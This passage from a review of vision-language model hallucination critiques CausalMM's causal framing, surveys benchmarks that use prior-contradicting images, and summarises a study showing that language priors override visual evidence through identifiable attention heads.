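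CausalMM describes its calculation as backdoor adjustment, but the calculation does not average over values of a confounder. The priors are part of the trained weights and, like the trained model in CORSAIR's graph, do not vary between inputs, so they cannot act as confounders. CausalMM measures how much the output depends on a particular set of attention weights, which is informative without the causal graph. It also uses a plausibility cut-off and samples its answers. Both of the explanations that Yin and colleagues gave for the earlier methods' gains could therefore also explain CausalMM's gains on POPE, although they did not test it.

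### Pictures that contradict the prior

POPE uses ordinary photographs, in which the expected answer is often correct. Recent benchmarks instead use images with unexpected content, which makes it easier to tell whether a model's answer comes from the image or from the prior.

- *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 images of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, to study models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. It asks either what colour the object in the picture is or what colour such an object usually is. The analysis keeps only cases in which the model answers both questions correctly, so it examines how a model handles the conflict, not how often it fails.
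- *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) introduces PriVE-Bench, which pairs each original image with a counterfactual one. The original shows whether the model can answer the question at all. For the counterfactual, the benchmark records both the correct answer and the wrong answer that the prior suggests.
- *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) has a language model invent scenes that defy common sense, such as a wooden boat in a modern bathroom, and an image generator draw them.

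Language priors still override images in recent open models. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) studied eleven of these models, with eight different architectures, on images that contradict the models' priors. It found that a model's choice depends separately on how clear the image is and how strong the prior is. Blurring the image reduced its influence on every kind of answer, whether the prior was weak or strong. This supports Leng and colleagues' assumption that a degraded image gives the prior more influence, at least for questions where the prior suggests a definite answer.

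Vankadaru and DuTell also located the attention heads through which the image affects the decision. When they removed these heads, the prior determined the decision. Amplifying the heads recovered only 12% to 33% of the cases in which the prior had overridden the image, and when the image was clear, no edit they tried made the model more likely to follow it. They conclude that a correction has to act on the model's ordinary pathway for reading images. Visual contrastive decoding leaves that pathway unchanged and adjusts only the final logits.
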